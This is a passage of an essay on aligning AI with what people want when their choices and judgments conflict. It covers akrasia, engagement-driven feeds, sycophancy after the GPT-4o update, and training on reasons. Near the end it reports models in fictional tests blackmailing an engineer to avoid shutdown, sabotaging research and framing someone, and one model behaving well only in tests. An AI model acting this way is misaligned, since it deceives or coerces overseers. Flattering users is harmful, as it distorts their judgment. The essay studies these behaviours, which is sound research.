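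Carrera and colleagues also estimated that, when choosing, participants acted as if later benefits were worth 55 per cent of their full value, but expected their future selves to count them at 84 per cent. Participants therefore expected to undervalue later benefits, but underestimated by how much.

This criticism applies strongly to the deadline experiments. Participants who set binding deadlines made an unfamiliar choice once, and nobody offered them an equally burdensome option with the opposite effect. The criticism applies less to the phone limits. In reply to Carrera and colleagues, Allcott and colleagues note that their participants kept and reset their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who set tighter limits also reported more addiction and a stronger desire to cut down. Allcott and colleagues also found evidence of self-control problems when they asked participants how much they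 valued payments for reducing their use, a method close to the one Carrera and colleagues prefer. A system should therefore learn more from a lock that Dana renews every week than from one she accepts the first time an app suggests it.

### When more engagement means less value

Companies that recommend videos or posts rarely ask people to commit to anything. They mostly infer what people want from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably be fine.

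In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. After each video, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, in which case the next one starts before the reflective self can consider leaving. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It continues to get something out of the session with probability *q* after each video, and once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. While it is still interested, each video is worth *v* on average. Each video also takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. If the user opens the app, the expected number of videos is

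$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the expected value to the reflective self is

$$S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the videos the reflective self wants. The second covers the videos the user watches afterwards only because the impulsive self keeps going. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose each video is worth 2 to Dana while she is interested, and her time is worth 1.

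| Content | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Value to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The app could double Dana's viewing from 4 videos to 8 by making the content more moreish or by making it interesting for longer. The first change removes all the value she gets from a session, and the second doubles it. Designers who recorded only session length could not tell the two changes apart, even if they cared about nothing but her welfare.

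If *p* rises above 0.8, Dana's reflective self expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stays away altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Whether she comes back therefore gives the app information that the length of her sessions does not. But this is a weak signal, because she might return to anything with a value above zero.

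Content that is more moreish, or harder to stop consuming, can also be more enjoyable to the reflective self. Value and engagement can then rise together for a while before value starts to fall. A general rule against tempting videos would therefore be a mistake, and designers need to know what kind of content they have.

Like Schapiro's account of giving up deliberation, the model better fits the nights when Dana lets the next video play than the nights when she deliberately picks one. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. The model shows how a company could go wrong if this assumption is true, but it gives no reason to accept it.

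### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

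Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices lower by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. So the algorithm did much as users wished on most subjects, but kept them reading political tweets they said they would rather not see.

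The political tweets that the algorithm chose were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. Across all topics, its selections also contained more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from each user's ten highest-rated tweets out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from leaving out attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents. A feed based on what people say they want could therefore show them less disagreement than one based on what they click. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the researchers could not tell whether users would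 have welcomed polite opponents if there had been more of them.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. Even a perfect sample would not settle how to interpret the ratings. Someone who trusts choices could say that people enjoy a political fight and are embarrassed to admit it in a survey, while a defender of the ratings could say that anger holds people's attention without giving them anything they value. Both would expect people to spend more time on the angry tweets and rate them lower, so the audit can show that clicks and ratings diverge over politics, but not which a feed should follow.

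## Is a person's better judgment a safer guide than their choices?

When people's clicks and ratings disagree, a feed could follow the ratings. More generally, a system could trust what people say they should do and treat any choice that conflicts with it as a lapse. This rule gives the right answer on Dana's usual evening but the wrong one in the version where going to bed early leaves her more tired. Philosophers have described more serious cases in which a person's choice is better than their judgment.

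### Huck and Emily

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up in Missouri, where people treated slaves as property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says the man is white and despises himself for being weak.

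Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's failure to turn in Jim, who has escaped slavery, as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He points out that all of Huck's reasons support his conscience, which tells him to turn Jim in. Jim's gratitude makes Huck feel sick, but Huck never thinks of friendship as a reason to protect him, and has no argument against slavery. A system that asked Huck what he should do and why would get a sincere answer supported by reasons, and if it trusted that answer, it would help him send Jim back.

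Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathies, without deciding in advance which to follow. A mother who can't bear to hand her screaming, sick child to a doctor is acting from sympathy, and she may be wrong. Principles help people to act well when they are angry, depressed or selfish and their sympathies are weak.

Huck learned his judgment from a slave-owning society, but people can also misjudge what is best for themselves. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly (2000) describes Emily, who has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. As the years pass she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should carry on. But her talents lie elsewhere, and the people who thrive in the programme are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse, still thinking that she ought to stay. In the blog post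 *acting rationally* (2019), which retells the story, she can explain a few years later why leaving was right.

Arpaly writes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Emily's decision conflicts with her best judgment but fits many of her other beliefs and desires. Alison McIntyre had argued in 1990 that a person's judgment can overlook some reasons or give them too little weight, so someone who acts against it may be doing what they have most reason to do. Arpaly says that following one's judgment can sometimes be significantly irrational when acting against it would be only trivially irrational (quoted in *Rational Akrasia*, 2009).

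Emily couldn't have said why she was leaving, but Arpaly denies that she was just lucky, because people often respond to reasons without deliberating. A tennis player, for example, can hit a brilliant shot with no time to think. In another version of the story, it dawns on Emily after three years that she should quit, because she has gradually taken in the evidence. If that change of mind is rational, it is hard to see why the same evidence could not have moved her to act slightly earlier, before her judgment changed.

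Arpaly does not advise anyone to act against their judgment. Nobody could follow such advice, because a person who decided it was best to ignore a judgment would already have changed it. But a system observing Emily could conclude that she should leave while she still thinks she should stay.

These examples show that a person's judgment can be worse than their choice, but not how often this happens. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton accepts that people often do the right thing akratically, but he thinks it is rare for someone to act for good moral reasons without any awareness of doing so. People want to think well of themselves, so they look for good reasons for what they do. Sympathy also tends to change what they believe, much as seeing something does.

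Holton doubts that even Huck was akratic. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour, he had Huck add that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". On Holton's reading, Huck had no settled judgment when he lied to the men. If Holton is right that people are usually this unsettled, a system would learn more by asking about their doubts as well as their verdict. Emily might have mentioned her restlessness even while insisting that she should stay.

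### Whether Huck's mistake is in his reasoning

Defenders of better judgment can agree that Huck did the right thing and still say that he did it through a fault in his reasoning. He concluded that he ought to turn Jim in and then failed to act on his own conclusion. That is a fault whether or not the conclusion was correct. They appeal to the enkratic requirement, the rational requirement to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, sets out two ways of stating it:

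- **Narrow:** If you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- **Wide:** Rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow version, once Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in, rationality requires him to intend to do so. On the wide version, rationality only forbids him from holding that judgment while lacking the intention, so he can comply by forming the intention or by giving up the judgment.

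John Broome defends the wide version. If the narrow version were true, and people ought to be rational, Huck could make it true that he ought to betray Jim just by judging that he ought to, a problem philosophers call bootstrapping. On Broome's version, a conflict between Dana's judgment and her intention means that one of them should change, but doesn't determine which. A system that always followed her judgment over her intention would be relying on the narrow version or on a further assumption about how reliable her judgments are.

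Hinchman argues that giving up the judgment can be good reasoning. If Emily repeatedly finds that she can't commit herself to staying, this may be a reason to distrust her conclusion and drop it. Forgetting the conclusion would also remove the conflict, but it would not be reasoning.

Niko Kolodny avoids bootstrapping in a different way, by denying that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. When Dana judges that she should stop watching, it seems to her that she has a reason to stop, which is why the requirement appears to have authority. But her reason, if she has one, is that she must get up early, and judging that she should stop does not add a second reason. Coates, in *The Enkratic Requirement*, likewise denies that such a judgment is a reason to act on it.

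Coates still thinks akrasia is always irrational, because it involves treating considerations inconsistently. In his example, Alex believes he should finish nursing school because nursing is respectable and people should finish what they start. He leaves because he has lost interest in nursing and has a talent for repairing motorcycles. Alex is inconsistent because his belief and his decision rest on different considerations. But the decision rests on the good ones, and Coates thinks the belief is the irrational part.

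A person's behaviour can also match their judgment by accident. Another of Coates's characters, Ryan, thinks he should exercise for his health but is too lazy to start. He finally starts in order to please his boss, although he believes he should resist being so obsequious. A system would be wrong to take his exercise as further evidence of how much he values his health.

Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, describes a case in which the judgment is reasonable too. Jane's emotions have always guided her to do the right thing, but she doesn't know how reliable they are. A philosophy professor convinces her, with sophisticated but unsound arguments, that she must never break a promise. She then breaks one in order to help someone in urgent need, and criticises herself for being weak. Safaei thinks that Jane responds correctly to her reasons for action, that her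 judgment is rational given the arguments she has heard, and that acting against it is still irrational.

Following her judgment would have led Jane to do the wrong thing. Safaei defends the habit of following one's judgment because it is valuable in the long run and people often can't tell when their judgment is leading them astray. This seems a better reason to be coherent than the claim that coherence has some value in every case. But it applies less well to an observer. A system that had seen Jane's perfect record would have good reason to trust her actions over her judgment, even though Jane did not.

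### Whether there are true preferences under the errors

Economists disagree in a similar way about how to correct people's choices. Standard economic theory assumes that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, and measures how well off people are by how far those preferences are satisfied. Experiments show that people's choices often violate this assumption. Behavioural welfare economists commonly treat the violations as mistakes and try to work out what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification and criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

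For example, Evans and colleagues' model of Alice and the donuts removes the effect of hyperbolic discounting and treats what remains as her real values. The method is most plausible when there is a clear error to remove. If Dana buys a cake because she misread its price, we can ask what she would have bought if she had read it correctly.

Suppose a diner chooses cake when it comes first on a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit comes first. She has made no mistake about either food; whichever comes first appeals to her more. Telling her about this effect might not settle which one she prefers. An economist who assumes that she must really prefer one of them is treating her as if she had consistent preferences that her psychology kept her from acting on. Infante and colleagues call this a model of a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they object that there is no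 psychological evidence for such an agent.

A defender of purification can define purified preferences without an inner agent, as those Dana would have if she made her attitudes consistent. But she could do that by choosing cake every time or fruit every time, just as Huck could satisfy the wide requirement in two ways, so consistency alone doesn't determine what she prefers. Imagining an ideal adviser doesn't determine it either if different procedures would produce advisers who disagree.

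The criticism is weaker for Dana's evenings, because she says at midnight, while watching, that she should be in bed. Calling her late night a mistake by her own standards doesn't require assuming a hidden agent. But Emily also thought she was making a mistake when she left.

On the purification view, a system that finds a conflict between Dana's choices and statements should work out what distorted them and correct for it. Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no underlying preference to discover, in which case a system that reported one would have made it up. They would rather help people choose than satisfy preferences that someone else has reconstructed.

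Dana's statements may not reveal a settled attitude either. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. If Dana is in a similar state about the importance of sleep, her sincerity at midnight does not show that she fully believes what she says.

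### What could decide a particular case

Even if people's judgments are usually more reliable than their choices, a system should not always follow the judgment when the two conflict. Suppose Dana's judgments are right 80 per cent of the time and her choices 70 per cent of the time, that the errors are independent, and that she has only two options. A conflict then means that one is right and the other wrong. The probability that her judgment is the right one is

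$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

So a system that always followed Dana's judgment would be wrong in 37 per cent of the cases where her judgment and choice conflict, although her judgment is wrong only 20 per cent of the time overall. The numbers are invented, and a real system could not learn them without some independent way to tell when Dana was right. But the example shows why a system should look for more evidence when the two conflict.

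Later regret is one possible source of evidence about whether Dana's judgment or her choice was right. Suppose she regrets a late night 70 per cent of the time when her judgment was right and 30 per cent of the time when her choice was right. If she regrets it the next morning, the probability that her judgment was right rises from 63 to 80 per cent. But if she were equally likely to feel regret in both cases, her regret would not change that probability. Huck, for example, feels bad after protecting Jim, then realises that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned him in. A system should therefore check whether Dana also regrets her early nights.

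A lack of regret can mislead too, because people often change their judgments to fit what they have done. McIntyre observed in 2006 that treating akrasia as especially irrational seems to reward this rationalisation. Someone who gives in and then decides it was for the best escapes the charge of akrasia, but McIntyre thinks that someone who gives in and admits the mistake has usually done better. A system that trusted people more when their statements matched their choices would also reward rationalisation.

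The stability of a judgment is useful evidence only if the person has learned something in the meantime. Emily reached the same conclusion for years because she discounted the same feelings every time, so asking her again would have added little. Asking her after a few months in another job would have been more informative. Similarly, Dana's view that she should stop at 11 would deserve more trust if she still held it after a week of early nights.

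The reasons people give are most useful when someone can check them. Dana says that an early night will leave her rested, and a sleep tracker could show that it doesn't. But no measurement would correct Huck's belief that Jim is Miss Watson's property, so a system would need moral standards of its own to see what was wrong with his argument. It also shouldn't favour an option just because the person can give more reasons for it, since Huck could give reasons only for turning Jim in, and Emily couldn't explain her decision until years later.

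When a person can't give reasons for a choice, a system can still look at which circumstances lead to it. Suppose that when Dana goes to bed early, she lies awake only after stressful days. If she stays up mainly on those days, she may be responding to something she overlooked when judging what was best. If she stays up mainly when the app starts the next video automatically, her judgment is probably the better guide.

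## Training language models on approval or on reasons and standards

Developers who train language models rarely know the circumstances behind a choice. They mostly have ratings, in which people mark one of two answers as better or give an answer a thumbs-up. A rating is both a choice and a judgment of quality, so it can go wrong in two ways. A rater may reward the answer she enjoys while thinking another is better, or she may wrongly think the enjoyable answer is better.

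### How approval becomes a target

In its simplest form, training on ratings pushes a language model towards whatever answers the reward model predicts people will prefer. The procedure doesn't check whether an answer is true or whether it helped anyone. That does no harm when people like the accurate answer best, but when they don't, training can exaggerate a small difference in preference. If 55 per cent of raters prefer to hear that five hours' sleep is enough, that answer gets the higher score. A model that only maximised its score would then give it every time, although 45 per cent of raters preferred the other answer.

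Dana rates the answer at 11 pm, but she doesn't find out how good the advice was until half past six the next morning, when nobody asks her to rate it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people say they want accurate answers when asked in general, but in the middle of a conversation they reward whatever feels right given what they already believe. Hiring professional raters only partly helps, because on subjects they don't know well, they tend to judge an answer by its length, fluency and confidence.

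One remedy is to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Dana might say that if five hours were not enough for her, she would want to know. Kazeev and Phan consider this an improvement but point out that her answer can still depend on her current beliefs. If she is certain that five hours is enough, she may not take the question seriously.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

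In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they like to hear rather than what is accurate or useful.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

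Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an accurate answer 3 points and a soothing one 2, and that 60 per cent of users give the accurate answer a thumbs-up, compared with 90 per cent for the soothing one. If each thumbs-up adds 2 points, the accurate answer averages 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 points and the soothing one 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. If the developers raise the value of a thumbs-up to 4 points, the averages become 5.4 and 5.6, and training starts to favour the soothing answer even though users' tastes have not changed.

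OpenAI mostly repeated the mistake in its checks before the release. Its standard tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It has since said that it will test for sycophancy and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when the numbers look good.

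This is a company's early account of its own error, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. But it shows that a developer can prefer a worse model for the same reason that a user prefers a worse answer.

### What flattering advice does to people

Milder sycophancy was common in other models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models more than 11,000 prompts, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average. Across the study, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates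 may differ.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either sycophantic or critical.

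On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. The effects on people's judgment were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a supportive one.

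Warning people that they are talking to a machine may not help much. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. The second group trusted the source less and thought the reply was worse, but the reply influenced them just as much.

These participants thought the flattering answer was better, and many described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or objective. They were not akratic, because an akratic user would choose the flattering answer while thinking the critical one better. A developer who stopped counting clicks and asked people to judge the quality of each answer would therefore still reward flattery.

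It is less certain that people would withdraw their approval on reflection. Cheng and colleagues collected all the ratings before telling participants how the chatbots worked, so participants had no chance to revise them. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery, but they did not test this.

The live chats also had no independent verdict on who was at fault. According to the preprint, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. Some people who preferred the sycophantic version may therefore have been right to. The imagined conflicts are better evidence, because the forum's members, who had nothing to gain, thought the person was in the wrong. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot,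 partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

### Standards suited to a role

Alignment researchers have often used preferences in place of values without much argument. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 frequently cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values.

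Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to a system's social role. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. People already judge each other this way. A pharmacist should warn a customer that two medicines are dangerous together, even if the customer would rather not hear it and gives the shop a bad review.

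One reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give for aligning systems with standards rather than preferences is that a person's preferences change and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what aligning a system with them would mean. At 11 am Dana prefers an early night, but at 11 pm she prefers another video, and a system told to satisfy her preferences would have to pick one. The standard that a good assistant answers health questions accurately applies at both times. Standards can differ by role, so a storytelling app could make things up for Dana while a medical app gives her accurate answers. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards.

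This works best for roles that people already understand. Pharmacists have had a long time to work out their duties to customers, but general-purpose AI assistants are new. When Dana asks for the next video, a good assistant might play it or might first mention her alarm, and we can't tell which from the word "assistant".

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think the problem starts with how systems and institutions represent values. In their example, a user wants meaningful connection. The recommender system records this as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. None of these measures shows whether the user found connection. "Full-stack" alignment means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time.

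Sen and others object that a ranking of preferences mixes values with everything else that affects choice, such as addiction and social pressure, and leaves out why a person prefers one thing to another. Written principles can include reasons, but the model has to interpret their vague words and may do so badly. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

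Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which give values a definite structure. They compare this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. A thick model should distinguish lasting values from passing impulses, represent values that people share, and carry over to new situations. A preference ranking might record that Dana puts sleep above videos. A thick model could also record that she values sleep because she has to work the next day, and that she would never give autoplay as a reason for staying up. A system using this model could then infer that her reason for going to bed early doesn't apply on holiday.

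Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations. They object that economists who try to correct preferences for bias need outside ideas about what is good for people in order to decide which choices to exclude. A version of this objection applies to their own approach, because a thick model also needs such ideas to classify Dana's viewing as a compulsion or a harmless taste. They reply that no method can avoid such ideas, since there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask a person to make, and choosing which to ask about already requires a view of what matters. They conclude that it is better to state that view openly. This is a good reason for openness, but it doesn't show that a thick model would classify Dana correctly.

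### A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan think that even coherent, widely shared preferences can be bad. In some places, people accept bribery as an ordinary way of getting things done, and a system aligned with local preferences would help them with it. Kazeev and Phan would instead give every system the same objective, competence, and three constraints on how to pursue it: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Users could still decide on language, style and the many questions of value that these constraints leave open.

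The proposal ties each requirement to something other than approval. Developers would judge competence by results, such as whether a business survived or a patient recovered, and accuracy partly by how well a system forecasts events. They would test honesty by checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. Lawfulness mainly means refusing to help with things like fabricating evidence or paying bribes.

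Honesty is a constraint and not part of the objective because lies can produce good results. People often do better with an inflated view of their chances, and a system that was rewarded only for results would learn to deceive them for their own good. Some invented figures for Dana's question about sleep show the difference:

| Answer | Users who approve | Chance she goes to bed | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
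| Five hours is plenty | 90% | 10% | No |
| Five hours is too little for most adults | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| The same, with a reminder of how tired she was on Tuesday | 55% | 40% | Yes |
| One short night will damage her heart | 30% | 60% | No |

Training on approval favours the first answer, and training on results favours the last. Under Kazeev and Phan's rule, the system instead gives the third, which has the best result of the honest answers. They allow a system to choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does, but not to make things up.

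The table is based on the assumption that going to bed is the right result to measure. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as success, but Dana's goal is in doubt. If it is to enjoy the evening, the best honest answer might be different. Their rule would prevent a system from lying to her for either purpose, but it doesn't specify which purpose the system should serve.

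The constraints are also less firm than they first appear, because users' preferences still affect how strict the standard is. Kazeev and Phan concede that users would abandon an assistant that lectured them whenever they asked for a sales pitch. Kazeev and Phan would let it write the pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and they describe the right level of integrity as somewhat above that of the surrounding society. They argue that the outside measures still determine which way the standard should move, and that developers can tighten it when institutions allow.

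### GRACE, an architecture built on reasons

Most training methods produce a single policy that combines what a system is trying to achieve with what it may do to achieve it. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that nobody can then inspect or dispute the second part separately. Their proposed architecture, GRACE, divides the work between three modules and an outside adviser:

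- The *Moral Module* works out which types of action are permitted. It stores rules that connect a kind of fact with a type of action that the fact favours, and it ranks some rules above others.
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the original AI agent, which chooses among the permitted actions according to its goal.
- The *Guard* checks whether the chosen action really is of a permitted type, and blocks it if not.
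- The *Moral Advisor*, which could be a person or a committee, points out wrong actions and explains what the system should have done and why.

If *o* is what the system observes, each decision takes three steps:

$$\Phi = M(o), \qquad a' = D(\Phi, o), \qquad a = G(a', \Phi, o)$$

The Moral Module *M* produces the set Φ of permitted types of action. The Decision-Making Module *D* proposes an action a′, and the Guard *G* either passes it on as the final action *a* or sends it back.

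Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules. Under the first, the fact that information is private is a reason to protect it. Under the second, which ranks higher, the fact that a patient has expressed a wish is a reason to follow it. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private and the message contains no request, so only the privacy rule applies, and the system protects the location and does nothing.

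The Moral Advisor objects that the system should have reported the danger, because it was foreseeable. The Moral Module therefore adds a third rule, that a foreseeable risk of harm favours reporting it, and ranks this rule above privacy. In another message, the patient announces the same plan but asks the system not to intervene. No rule ranks reporting against the patient's wish, so the Moral Module permits both options and leaves the decision to the agent. If the agent proposes a phone call, the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

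The design is attractive because anyone can see which rule led to the first mistake in the example, and the Advisor can correct it by giving a reason, without retraining the agent on thousands of ratings. However, the corrected system may still leave a suicidal patient alone at the patient's request. Raz thought that reasons often leave several options open, but here both options are open only because nobody has ranked two of the rules. GRACE does not distinguish between a real permission and a gap in its instructions.

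The Moral Module also has to detect from a patient's words that harm is foreseeable, and a well-chosen rule is useless if the module misses the signs. Jahn and colleagues cite two small programs that show the idea can be implemented, one for a reinforcement learning agent and one for a language model, but they report no measurements. They plan to test how much the extra modules reduce performance, how reliably the system follows its rules in new situations, and whether it can learn from real human overseers.

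### Teaching a model why

Developers can also put reasons into the training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting this in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of test, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

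| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains its values and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. Adding explanations made a much larger difference. In the last row's examples, users faced the dilemma rather than the AI. They asked for advice about situations in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth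 as many tokens (words or parts of words), and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. Their results fit this conclusion but don't quite prove it. Claude produced the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to agree more closely with its *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, so examples of ethical advice were not enough by themselves. But the rewriting may also have improved the answers in ways other than their reasoning. The researchers also recommend combining explanations with examples of good behaviour.

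In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the remaining blackmail shows that the model had not absorbed everything it read.

Training a model directly on test-like cases can also make it behave well in the tests without preventing misbehavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In very different situations, though, it misbehaved much more often than later models that had not had this training. Explaining reasons seems to help a model extend what it has learned to new cases, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably. These experiments also did not measure whether training on reasons makes a model less sycophantic.

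### Who chooses the standards

The main objection to all these proposals is that someone has to choose the standards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models among its contributors, but most people who use Claude had no say in it. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that an earlier version relied on explicit principles, while the new one asks for judgment about particular situations. The choice of standards therefore matters more than it used to, because a user can check fairly easily whether a model has followed an explicit rule, but not whether it has shown good judgment.

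Defenders of written standards can reply that training on ratings also requires someone to decide who gives the ratings, what to ask them and how much each signal counts. In April 2025, one such decision changed ChatGPT for its users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and that no single default could suit them all. Critics can at least read a written standard and dispute it.

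Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest answering the objection by letting people negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan warn that a fair procedure may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them, and propose relying on facts about the world instead of anyone's approval. But someone still has to decide which facts to measure, and people disagree about this even when they use the same word.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But some people who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about whether a model should refuse certain requests or behave like a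 human. They typically wrote only a few sentences, so these may be first thoughts rather than settled convictions. Even so, a developer who enforces one version of truthfulness will disappoint some of the people who asked for it.

Such disagreements are a good reason to keep asking people what they want. Designers can be wrong about what is good for users, and may not notice if they consult only their own principles. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Although user ratings helped cause the problem with the GPT-4o update, user feedback was also among the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw it. Cheng and colleagues also relied on people's opinions, identifying sycophancy by comparing the models' verdicts with those of strangers on a forum. Strangers have less reason than the user to prefer a flattering answer, but they can still share a prejudice, as Huck's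 neighbours would have if they had voted against Jim.

Opinions are most useful as a check if developers keep some of them out of training. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, points out that training a model on cases like those in a test makes the test a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Likewise, once developers have trained a model to avoid complaints, a low number of complaints may mean only that it has learned to say what people like to hear.

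## What a system may do when a person acts against their own judgment

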